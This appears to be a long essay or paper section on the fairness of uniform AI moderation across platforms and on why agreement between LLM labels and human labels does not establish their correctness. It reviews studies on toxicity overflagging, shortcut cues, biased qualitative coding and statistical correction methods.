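Inconsistent labelling is usually a nuisance and sometimes an injustice, even though the hardening argument can make it sound valuable. If two people post the same joke and a platform removes only one of the posts because a different moderator was on duty, the person who lost the post has been treated worse for no good reason. It would be unfair in the same way for a court sentence to depend on which judge was available.

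Uniformity also removes noise that harms people. If a system applied the criteria for major depression the same way to every patient, treatment would no longer depend on which clinician a patient happened to see, though the diagnosis would be no more valid. Patients could also learn the criteria in advance and challenge a diagnosis that didn't follow them.

Faults are easier to find and correct in a single system. An auditor can give a model thousands of pairs of posts that differ only in the group they mention, as Wang and Song did, and measure the bias precisely. Testing several thousand moderators this way would be slow, and many of them would guess the purpose of the test. Correcting the model changes every later decision, whereas a company that finds bias among its moderators has to retrain each of them and hope it works. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its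 Critics*, make a similar point about hiring. If every firm uses the same algorithm, its ranking directly explains who gets a job, but if each firm uses its own, discrimination can result from many rankings combined with the order in which firms hire.

The case for uniform labelling is strong, but it has limits. People who want like cases treated alike still have to decide which cases are alike. An insult between friends resembles an insult between strangers in wording but not in effect, so a rule that treats them identically can still be a bad one. Auditors face the same difficulty. They can detect a bias against women because almost everyone agrees that hateful statements about women and about other groups should get the same label, but they can't correct a disputed boundary in the same way until someone decides where it should be.

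The fairness argument also applies mainly within one institution. A user can reasonably complain that a platform removed her joke and kept an identical one. Her complaint is weaker if another platform with different rules would have kept her joke, just as a writer cannot demand that every magazine accept the same articles. The argument for treating users of one platform alike therefore doesn't justify giving every platform the same model.

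### Why jobs differ from posts

Hedden and Raghavan offer the most thorough defence of monoculture. They examine the objections that it shuts people out, that it changes how much control people have over their prospects, and that it wastes information. They find the exclusion objection unconvincing and think the information objection has some force. Most of their analysis concerns hiring, and several of their conclusions depend on the number of jobs being fixed.

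When the number of jobs is fixed, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if every firm uses the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, and so on. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate is left without a job in 2 of the 6 possible orders if the firms share a random ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders if each firm has its own. The chance is one in three either way, because two of the three candidates always get jobs.

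This reply does not apply to posts. A platform that removes one post doesn't have to keep another, so the number of excluded authors isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that monoculture can exclude more people where there is no quota. For example, every film award jury could give its prize to the same actor. They also consider firms that hire everyone above a fixed score, but object that separate algorithms would then exclude fewer people only because the example includes an unstated increase in jobs. That objection is fair for employment, but platforms can keep more posts without creating anything scarce.

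Another of Hedden and Raghavan's replies also fails without a quota. They argue that separate algorithms may not protect minorities in hiring, because a candidate can miss out on every job without any algorithm ranking her near the bottom, if other people come first each time. Posts don't compete for a limited number of places, so an author is shut out of every platform only if every platform's system removes the post. Separate algorithms therefore do protect minorities when the decision is about posts, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all ninety are.

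The difference also strengthens an argument that Creel made later. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel holds that people shut out by a monoculture could reasonably reject it if some easily adopted alternative would exclude fewer people, not just different ones. Such an alternative is hard to find in hiring. In the ten-platform example, independent decisions easily meet this condition, although someone whose address appears in a post could reasonably reject independent decisions.

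The worry about information rests partly on a result in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Two firms each hire one person, using either their own imperfect evaluator or a shared algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be more accurate than either evaluator, and both firms can be right to prefer it, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire chooses from the remaining candidates using the same ranking, with the same errors, and an independent evaluation would often serve it better.

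Labels without a quota don't produce this paradox, because one platform's correct decision doesn't use up anything another platform needs. If ten independent platforms are each right about 70% of posts and a shared model is right about 75%, switching to the model raises the average number of correct decisions per post from 7 to 7.5. But the platforms lose the chance to combine their decisions. A majority vote of the ten, with a coin toss to settle ties, would have been right about 90% of the time. Platforms rarely hold such votes, so they may lose little in practice.

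Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single system can combine many models. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged the firms' separate estimates did better than either the separate estimates or an ordinary shared ranking. They admit that such a system may be too expensive to build, since it requires keeping all the separate evaluators. When a category is disputed, averaging can also hide disagreement that users might want to know about, such as when half the models call a post hateful under one definition and half call it harmless under another.

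### What nobody learns about removed posts

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, and this objection applies to posts better than to jobs. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options of unknown quality, such as two restaurants. Each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, everybody may abandon it, and nobody will find out that it was better. When people are in groups that don't share information, at least one group may keep going there. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option.

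This proof assumes that anyone can choose either option whatever other people do. That isn't true of hiring, where firms have to try lower-ranked candidates because other firms have hired the best ones, but it is true of moderation. Suppose platforms disagree about whether to allow graphic descriptions of self-harm by people who are recovering from it. If some allow them, researchers can study whether readers are harmed or helped. If one shared model removes them everywhere, researchers can't get that evidence, and the rule may survive because nobody has tested it.

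This is the best support for the claim that uniform labelling makes a boundary hard to revise. It requires only a lack of evidence about the alternative, not a change in people's identities or in any institution. But Hedden and Raghavan note that a little experimentation is often enough to restore learning, and that companies such as Google and Netflix already show some results they expect to be worse. A platform could likewise leave up a random sample of borderline posts, though this would be hard to defend for threats or home addresses.

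### Choosing where to be uniform

Uniformity across institutions is easiest to defend when a fact or a single public rule determines the correct label, because any variation is then an error. A blood test should give the same result in every hospital, and a country needs one answer to whether someone is old enough to vote. The case for uniformity is weaker when institutions may legitimately choose different rules. For example, a forum for grieving parents and a forum for political satire might define "harassment" differently. If both accept a supplier's default boundary, their labels will be consistent with each other, but few of their users have asked for that.

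Creel's preferred remedy is for firms to randomize some decisions. If ten platforms each tossed their own coin for every borderline post, the chance that all ten would remove a given post would fall back to 1 in 1,024. But two users of the same platform could then post the same joke and get different results, and the fairness argument is an objection to exactly that.

Platforms could avoid this by randomizing the choice of model instead of each decision. Each platform could randomly pick one of several equally accurate versions, such as those Gomez and colleagues trained, and keep it for a year. Users of one platform would get consistent treatment, while an author rejected because of one version's random seed might succeed on another platform. This would have a modest effect, since any two of those versions usually agreed, and it wouldn't correct a bad definition that all the versions had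 learned. Some platforms would have to write different definitions to address that.

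## Why agreement with human labels does not establish correctness

Developers usually check a model by comparing its labels with human labels. A close match rules out some faults, such as labels that are mostly noise. But the model and the people may share a mistake, or the model may reach the right labels by using a feature that is only correlated with the category. Its errors may also be rare on average but common in the cases someone wants to compare.

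### Mistakes that people and models share

A shared mistake is hard to detect without an outcome that doesn't depend on the raters. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024) used such an outcome in *Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* At speed-dating events in 2007, students talked to each partner for four minutes and later said whether they wanted to exchange contact details. In 23% of pairs, both said yes. The researchers gave transcripts of 964 dates to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and asked how likely each pair was to match. Four people answered the same question after reading 500 of the transcripts, and another group watched videos of the dates.

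GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real outcome at only 0.12, and the readers' predictions at 0.13. People who watched the videos did better, at 0.31. But GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.21 and 0.35, depending on the question and on whether the people had seen the video. GPT-4 and the readers therefore agreed with each other more than either matched what the daters did. GPT-4 was also more consistent than the readers, though no more accurate. On average, its three runs agreed at 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the readers agreed at 0.46.

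GPT-4 and the human raters both overestimated how well positive words, such as "good" and "love", predicted a match. The use of positive words had a correlation of 0.28 with GPT-4's predictions and 0.19 with people's, but only 0.05 with actual matches. Talk about money was one of the clearest signs that a pair would not match, but neither GPT-4 nor the human raters took it into account.

Pita concludes that a shared folk theory of attraction produced the agreement. This may be partly true, but positive words cannot explain much of it. If positive words were all that the two sets of ratings had in common, the ratings would correlate at only 0.28 × 0.19, or about 0.05. GPT-4 and the readers may also have relied on some of the same good evidence. Their predictions were weak partly because a transcript leaves out what the daters looked like and how they spoke.

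A shared mistake can also come from the question the judges are given. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* examines teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together. The experimenter, Carson Rodrigues, gave the booking agent the wrong destination. When the agents could read all of one another's messages, the share of facts a judge model marked as wrong rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this to mean the error had spread through the team.

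But the judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. If a planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task said Barcelona, the judge counted this as an error, although the planner had only noticed the mistake. Rodrigues then had three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, relabel 1,832 messages and separate the errors an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. When he counted both, sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.20, much as before. When he counted only the asserted errors, the rate changed by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from no change. Of 50 messages by teammates who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew his original claim.

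The three newer models could tell a report from an assertion when asked. A human annotator following the original instructions would presumably have flagged the same sentences as GPT-4o mini, so even perfect agreement with people would not have revealed the problem. A company that used the original score to choose agents would favour those that did not mention a colleague's mistake.

No human has yet checked the new labels. In later trials with Claude models as judges, sharing messages lowered the rate of asserted errors when two judges both had to find an error, but raised it by 0.016 when one was enough. The distinction between asserting and reporting an error holds under both rules, but the claim that no errors spread is less certain.

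### Right labels for the wrong reason

A model can match people's labels by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. Pita describes an experiment in which researchers trained several models, including BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. A sentence often implies another that shares most of its words. For example, "The dog chased the cat into the garden" implies "The dog chased the cat." But "The dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "The cat chased the dog", which uses the same words. On cases chosen so that relying on shared words would give the wrong answer, the models were right less than 10% of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. Human experts scored 97%. A test made up of ordinary sentences would not have exposed the models' reliance on shared words.

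This can cause more trouble in social research, because a cue may be more common in one group than in another. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists labelled 789 of the interviews, and the researchers compared these labels with labels from GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 categories.

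The models' instructions limited one category, religious aspiration, to hopes for the future and excluded religious activities the child already took part in. A model that applied this label whenever the word "Quran" appeared would often be right, but it would mislabel a mother's remark that her daughter was reading the Quran.

GPT-3.5 did best of the three. It gave the same answer as the sociologists 90.9% of the time, but most categories were rare, and its average F1 score was only 0.41. Small classifiers trained on some of the sociologists' labels reached 0.54.

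The pattern of the errors was more worrying than their number. If a model makes mistakes at random, a researcher with enough interviews can usually still tell which of two groups expresses an aspiration more often. Ashwin and colleagues tested whether the errors were related to facts about the family, such as the parents' refugee status or the child's sex. They found a relationship in one of 19 categories for the small classifiers and in many categories for the language models. In GPT-3.5's labels, parents were significantly more likely to express low educational ambitions for sons than for daughters. The sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this, and a larger set of interviews labelled by the small classifiers suggested a slight difference in the opposite direction.

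These models are now very old, and the researchers only suspected that later ones would have the same problem. They also did not find out what the models were reacting to. Pita thinks the models were reacting to features of the text that varied with refugee status and the child's sex. Ashwin and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably contained little about people like those interviewed. The interviews had also been machine-translated into English, which may have made the models' task harder.

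The test used the sociologists' labels as the standard throughout, which gave the small classifiers an advantage. It therefore could not reveal a mistake that the sociologists made consistently. The same problem arises with models trained on psychiatric diagnoses.

### The word "you"

Researchers often ask whether online discussions become more toxic as they go on. Most have measured this with Perspective, and many will probably turn to language models when it shuts down. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, tests whether the models' ratings would lead to the same answer as people's ratings.

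Yue and Vance used 1.25 million comments from news sites. Most comments had four raters, who saw each comment without the one it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 then answered the same question as the raters.

Haiku flagged non-toxic comments much more often when they contained "you" or a related word, such as "your". The table compares Haiku with a single human rater, who was scored against the majority of the comment's other raters.

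| Non-toxic comments with | Flagged by Haiku | Flagged by one human rater |
|---|---|---|
| No "you" | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

For example, Haiku labeled the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same comment with "they" in place of "you".

People address one another more as a conversation continues. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained "you" or a related word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Haiku therefore mislabeled more non-toxic comments as toxic deeper in the threads. According to its labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but according to the human labels it fell by 0.12 points.

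To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible for the difference between Haiku's trend and the human one, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" throughout a 5% sample of the comments. This removed about two thirds of the difference. When they compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference disappeared. Some of the difference may therefore come from things that accompany the word, such as arguing with someone directly.

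The obvious remedies made the problem worse. Telling Haiku that merely addressing someone isn't toxic widened the gap, and so did showing it the comment each reply responded to. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering widened the gap most.

All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged non-toxic comments too often if they contained "you", but the effect on the trend varied. When the models flagged about as many comments as people did, Claude Sonnet 5.5 distorted the trend most, and Gemma 3 27B didn't clearly distort it. Haiku also overflagged these comments on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but less often, and usually not enough to create a false rise.

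### How errors create a trend

Suppose there are equal numbers of comments at every depth, from 0 for the comment that starts a thread to 6 for the deepest replies, and 10% of the comments at each depth are toxic. Two labellers both catch 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 8% of the non-toxic ones overall. Labeller A wrongly flags 8% at every depth. Labeller B's rate of wrong flags rises by one percentage point per level, from 5% at depth 0 to 11% at depth 6.

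| Depth | Truly toxic | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 10% | 15.2% | 17.9% |

At depth 6, B flags 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 11% = 17.9% of comments. Both labellers have a κ of 0.58 with the truth, because κ depends only on the total number of errors of each type. But A correctly reports no trend, while B reports that toxicity rises by 0.9 points per level. A labeller whose false positive rate fell from 11% to 5% with depth would also have a κ of 0.58, but would report that discussions become more civil.

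Yue and Vance prove a general version of this. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, which is the share of toxic comments that a labeller flags, and let FPR be the false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Then

labeller's trend = (TPR − FPR) × reference trend + F + T

F measures how much false positives change with depth, and T does the same for true positives. To calculate each trend, we give comments deeper than average a positive weight and shallower ones a negative weight. F is zero if false positives are spread evenly across depths, because their weights cancel out, and positive if they are concentrated among deep replies.

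When errors are unrelated to depth, F and T are both close to zero, and the errors only shrink the trend. Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others, so TPR − FPR was about 0.46. Errors unrelated to depth would therefore have shrunk the human trend of −0.12 to about −0.06, but could not have turned it into a rise. About 90% of the difference between Haiku's trend and the human trend came from F.

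A textbook correction for labelling errors divides the labeller's trend by TPR − FPR. This undoes the shrinking but also enlarges F and T. For Haiku, it increases a false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

### What a κ of 0.9 leaves open

Haiku's κ was only 0.25, while a single human rater scored 0.43 against the others. A careful researcher might have rejected Haiku for that reason, but even a much higher κ would not have guaranteed the right trend.

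A labeller that flags as many comments as the human majority does and has a κ of 0.9 agrees with the majority on about 98.6% of the comments. The remaining 1.4% is about 17,600 comments, half of them toxic comments it misses and half non-toxic comments it flags. κ does not depend on where in a thread these errors occur. Toxicity would appear to rise by 1.65 points per level if all the misses were as near the start of a thread as possible and all the wrongly flagged comments were as deep as possible, and to fall by 1.30 points per level if the positions were reversed. Yue and Vance show that practically any trend between these limits is also possible.

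Real labellers are unlikely to make errors in such a contrived pattern. In the tests, a higher κ usually went with a smaller distortion, and no labeller with a κ of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. But κ was a poor guide for choosing between language models or prompts. When all seven models flagged about as many comments as the human majority, the two Claude models agreed most with that majority but distorted the trend most. Adding eight worked examples to Haiku's prompt raised its κ from 0.25 to 0.27 but widened the gap between its trend and the human one by 0.29 points per level.

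Measuring agreement separately at each depth would have revealed the problem. But a researcher has to know in advance which comparison matters, and others may later use the same labels to make a different comparison.

### Whether the human majority was right

Yue and Vance treat the majority label from a few raters as correct. Perhaps the raters missed subtle hostility in comments that address someone directly, and Haiku detected it.

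Several results count against this. Yue and Vance found that, among comments no rater had called toxic or marked as containing an insult or similar offence, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without "you" and 42.9% of those with four or more second-person words. Another group of raters had seen the comment that each reply answered, so they knew whom it addressed, but their labels didn't show toxicity rising with depth in the thread either. The news sites' own moderators did reject non-toxic comments more often at greater depth, but their rejection rate rose by 0.25 percentage points per level, about a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false positive rate.

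This is good evidence that Haiku was not applying "toxic" as these people do, but it doesn't show whether half the votes is the right threshold. The result about depth doesn't depend much on the threshold. In the 5% sample, toxicity fell slightly with depth whether a comment needed 30% or 80% of the votes to count as toxic.

Another of the study's results does depend on how raters' votes are turned into labels. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one when the majority of all the raters decided the labels, but only 1.63 times as likely when one randomly chosen rater did. Raising the share of votes required from 30% to 80% increased the figure from 1.96 to 3.72. People who disagree about how many objections make a comment toxic will therefore also disagree about how much more likely toxic comments are to get toxic replies, and a model can't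 match all of these figures at once.

### How researchers usually check labels

Comparison with human labels is often the only check that researchers report. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals for papers that used language models to measure social concepts. They found 27 papers describing 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 others, usually a comparison with reference labels.

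Some of these comparisons were weak. One paper had human labels for only 50 of its 68,000 posts. Others took their reference labels from an existing program, such as one that counts emotional words, and most did not check whether the program worked for the task.

In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive and left the model to interpret the word. If the human annotators had no definition either, high agreement might show that the model and the annotators interpreted the word similarly, but readers would not know what that interpretation was. Desai and colleagues point out that researchers who leave a concept undefined risk losing control of what they are measuring.

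Developers of benchmarks do somewhat better at defining their terms. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 78% defined what they meant to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so many readers could not tell whether a difference between two models was larger than chance would produce. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them coded the same papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52.

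Researchers also use agreement with people to justify using models as judges. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that this assumes the human judgments were valid. Their example is SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once, and were told to consider whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. Later researchers compared models' ratings with these but gave the models a different task. One team used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition. Another asked which of two summaries was more "fluent" without defining the word. A correlation between such ratings shows that people and models tend to prefer the same summaries, but they may be judging different qualities.

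The same difficulty arises in tests of AI agents. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. This isn't always a fault, because there is no second rater to agree with when, for example, a program checks whether an agent booked the right flight. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate common problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

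Caban's more important point is that judges can agree about evidence that is itself misleading. Many tests use a language model to play the customer, and in one study an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the model used. Two judges who read the same simulated conversations might agree on every score, even though real customers would have behaved differently. The tasks can also be flawed. Caban cites research in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. Any two people who applied the test's scoring rule correctly would have agreed on those passes.

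## Tests that can separate agreement from correctness

Agreement scores miss these faults, but other tests can catch many of them. An evaluator can edit a text and see whether the label changes, compare the label with other measures, or check it against what later happens to the people concerned. Each test relies on different assumptions, and which test to use depends on what is supposed to make the label correct.

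### Editing the text

The most direct way to find out what a model responds to is to edit a case and have the model label it again. The label should stay the same after an edit that is irrelevant to the category, such as correcting a typo, and change after an edit that takes the case out of the category. Evaluators need both kinds of edit, because a model that labeled everything toxic would pass the typo test.

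*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measured both for seven language models that judged whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study of one river basin concludes that a method "may improve performance in this basin". A judge should keep its verdict if the sentence is made more formal, but change it if "this basin" becomes "all basins" or "may improve" becomes "substantially and consistently improves". The researchers compared the judges at cutoffs where each kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become stronger.

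The study had human annotators decide which edits matter and set a minimum level of agreement among them, since a model that chose the edits would in effect be grading its own work. An edit can change more than the evaluator intended. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they", Haiku flagged fewer non-toxic comments, but it also flagged fewer of the toxic ones (65.1% instead of 74.0%). Some insults may really be milder when they are about someone else, but nobody asked people to judge the edited comments.

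When a category is contested, people may not agree on how an edit should affect the model's answer. For example, an evaluator could take a post containing a slur and change its author from an outsider to a member of the group the slur targets. The test will show whether the model responds to the author's identity, but people who disagree about reclaimed slurs will also disagree about whether the model should respond to it.

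### Splitting the category into parts

In June 2026, Pita proposed a method called grain calibration. The researcher splits a category into yes-or-no questions that follow from the theory behind it and that a model can answer from the text. The model answers each question separately and quotes the passage that supports its answer. A stated rule then combines the answers into a label. For the moral foundation of care, the questions might be whether the text mentions suffering, whether someone's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. A hospital's record of an injury would get yes on the first two and no on the third. When a label is wrong, the researcher can see which answer caused the error.

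The June paper had no data of its own, but a trial followed in July. Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, used 748 Reddit comments that people had labelled for appeals to authority and that a language model had translated into Portuguese. A comment counted if it met this rule:

(D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃

D means the comment refers to an authority or the social order. A₁ means it takes a stance on obedience or order, A₂ that it judges how someone uses power or whether they should have it, and A₃ that it takes a stance on hierarchy or tradition as values. Merely mentioning a president is not enough, because it meets D but none of the A conditions.

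Pita compared the labels from this rule with the labels each model gave when it read the whole definition and answered a single question. The "recovery gap" is the F1 score for the single question minus the F1 score for the combined answers, both measured against the human labels.

| Model | F1, single question | F1, combined answers | Recovery gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA (Portugal's publicly funded model) | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
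| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

On the single question, AMALIA did nearly as well as models about eight and thirteen times its size. But the combined answers recovered only half of its score. Pita concludes that the other half probably came from shortcuts, such as labelling any moral outrage near a politician's name.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that AMALIA may be bad at answering the separate questions. It found a reference to an authority or the social order in only 17.9% of the comments Pita had set aside for the main test, although people had labelled half of the full collection as appeals to authority. Pita does have some evidence of shortcuts. AMALIA wrongly flagged 46 comments that the human annotators had unanimously rejected, and AI readers attributed 36 of these errors to surface features. However, two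 of these readers agreed on only 63% of cases before a third pass settled their differences.

A small gap is also limited evidence. As Pita points out, it shows that a model can reach the human labels by answering the theory's questions, not that it works through those questions when asked the single question. The method also assumes that the theory is right. If the theory of care is mistaken, a model that follows it perfectly will measure the wrong thing.

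### Comparing the label with other measures

Labels should agree with other measures of the same construct and differ from measures of something else. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) applies this to a model that scored consultation submissions for concern about safety, concern about rights, and trust. Five runs agreed at 0.994 or more on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers still wanted to compare the scores with an outside instrument before using them in place of survey answers. They planned to check agreement as well as correlation, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is always two points higher.

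Comparing one measure with another is more informative when the two are quite different, as Campbell and Fiske argued. For example, a survey of the people who received a post is a more independent check than a second person reading the same post.

It is just as important to check that a measure is distinct from measures of other constructs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for a personality questionnaire designed for language models, using Campbell and Fiske's method to compare the results with those of an established human questionnaire. The prediction was that "boldness" would correlate with openness, and that traits unrelated in theory would not correlate. A moderation team could similarly check whether its harassment flags correlate more strongly with recipients' complaints than with swearing.

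Evaluators can also run this kind of check on the reference labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well programs given only surface features, such as length, could reproduce the labels in five public datasets. On pairs of answers, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels. A judge could therefore agree with these labels fairly often without assessing what the labels are supposed to measure.

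When researchers have many measures, they can use a factor model, which explains the correlations among scores by a few underlying factors. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that this can go wrong with language models' benchmark scores, because ordinary factor models produce one dominant factor that seems to reflect little more than the language model's size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence a language model's capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on how performance grows with size.

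Nobody seems to have used this approach on moderation labels, but the same problem could easily arise there. If flags for toxicity, hate speech and harassment all followed one factor, a factor model would find that pattern, but people would have to judge whether the factor was hostility or something else, such as the length of the post.

### Predicting an outcome

An outcome is especially useful when nobody used it to make the labels. In the speed-dating study, such an outcome showed that GPT-4 and the human readers both judged attraction poorly. The personality study compared models' questionnaire answers with ratings of 2,500 responses to prompts designed to show how the models behave. Human ratings were the main standard, because model judges might share biases with the models they were rating. The study reports a gap between self-report and behaviour.

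The outcome has to be connected to the construct. People who receive abusive messages may leave a platform, but people also leave because they are bored. Acting on a label can also change the outcome. If a platform hides every message it flags and this works, the recipients may be no more likely to leave than anyone else, and the flags will look useless. The platform can avoid this by collecting outcomes before it acts on the labels, or by randomly choosing which flags to act on.

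Some categories have no outcome to check labels against. If a woman lies to comfort her dying father, nothing that happens afterward will show whether the lie was wrong, unless people already agree to judge the lie by its consequences.

### Correcting estimates with human labels

Researchers often need a total or a trend, not a correct label for every case. They can have people label a random sample and use it to measure the model's average error. For a percentage:

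corrected estimate = model's percentage for all cases + (people's percentage in the sample − model's percentage in the sample)

Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 posts. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 13% and people flag 8%. The corrected estimate is 12 + (8 − 13) = 7%. On average, this correction gives the figure people would have reached by labelling all 100,000 posts, however bad the model is. A better model makes the estimate more precise.

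This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. A refined version, PPI++, relies less on the model when its labels are less helpful. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) makes the same correction, but researchers can also give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, as long as they know those chances. A case with a 1-in-10 chance of selection then counts ten times, to stand in for similar cases that nobody labelled.

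Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, uses this freedom to choose where human labels will help most. People label a small first batch of comments, and a statistical model learns to predict their labels for the rest. Threadsafe then selects comments for people to label in four more rounds, favoring those that strongly affect the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. With 1,000 human labels, its estimate of the change in toxicity per reply level typically had a margin of error of 0.54 percentage points. This was precise enough to rule out the false rise of 0.93 points in Haiku's labels, but not to establish the slight fall in the human labels.

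In simulations with 250 human labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the human figure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for DSL and 89% for PPI++. A cruder method used the labeled sample to turn the model's answers into probabilities and averaged them, without correcting for where the errors fell. Its intervals contained the human figure 21% of the time with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000, because the extra labels only narrowed the interval around the wrong answer.

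All of these methods estimate the figure that human labelling would give. The formula uses people's labels where a test of validity would need the truth, so if the raters all make the same mistake, the corrected estimate will include it and still have a reassuringly narrow interval. Changing the number of raters or what they see can also change the figure being estimated. The methods therefore help an estimate reflect the results of a particular labelling process. This is very useful when the process determines which label is right, as when trained people apply a written rule, but it is not evidence that the estimate measures a construct such as toxicity.

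### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers can keep every rater's judgment instead of taking a majority vote, and a platform can send disputed cases to people who have more time and context. A platform can't ask five people about every post, so it needs a way to predict which posts raters will disagree about.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had GPT-5.4 Nano judge each post five times with different instructions, such as to focus on harm, free expression or the law. Each "agent" decided whether to keep the post and explained why. Wawer and Chudziak suspected that people would disagree most about posts on which the agents gave similar explanations but reached different decisions, since the agents might have understood the post the same way but weighed it differently.

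They tested this on 1,000 posts from a hate speech dataset. Their measure correlated with human disagreement at 0.41. When they used it to pick out the quarter of posts that divided people most, its F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for a measure based only on how much the explanations differed. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

The agents split three to two on 762 of the posts, so sending every split to a person would save little work. The agents gave similar explanations in only 127 of those splits. Wawer and Chudziak regard posts as good candidates for automation when at least four agents agreed and gave similar explanations, but people disagreed more about those posts than about ones where the agents had agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance.

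The method also can't show why people disagree. One post complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". Raters may have disagreed about how far to protect political speech, or they may not have known who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak have not yet tested the method with professional moderators.

A model's own confidence may be only a partial guide to which labels people should check. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four small open models were less certain about texts that divided people. But when a model chose a label that none of the human raters had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A platform that sent only uncertain cases to people would tend to miss these labels. Some of them may have been defensible, though, because three of the four datasets averaged fewer than six raters per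 text, and another rater might have agreed with the model.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is also not enough. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that asking a model what share of people would say yes almost always predicted human disagreement better than sampling its own answer ten times. Models trained to reason about problems with a single correct answer did worse than comparable chat models on the cases that divided people most, although reasoning step by step helped the chat models. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

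Even a perfect prediction of the raters' disagreement is useful only if the raters include the people whose views matter. Five raters with similar backgrounds might agree about a word even though members of the community it refers to disagree about it.

### Relabelling under rival definitions

When people dispute a definition, an evaluator can apply each version to the same cases and count how many labels change. Berlin and Swanda did this with definitions of non-violent crime and hate speech. Yue and Vance did something similar with two related concepts, toxicity and hate speech. Haiku labeled 47.6% of the comments in one Reddit collection as toxic, but only 14.8% as hate speech. On the social network Gab, the figures were 63.6% and 41.0%.

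The choice of concept also affected a conclusion one might draw from the labels. In Haiku's labels, the rate of hate speech on Gab fell by about one percentage point with each level of reply, but the rate of toxicity did not. Evaluators should therefore report both how many labels change and whether the main finding changes. If neither changes much, the dispute about the definition may matter little in practice.

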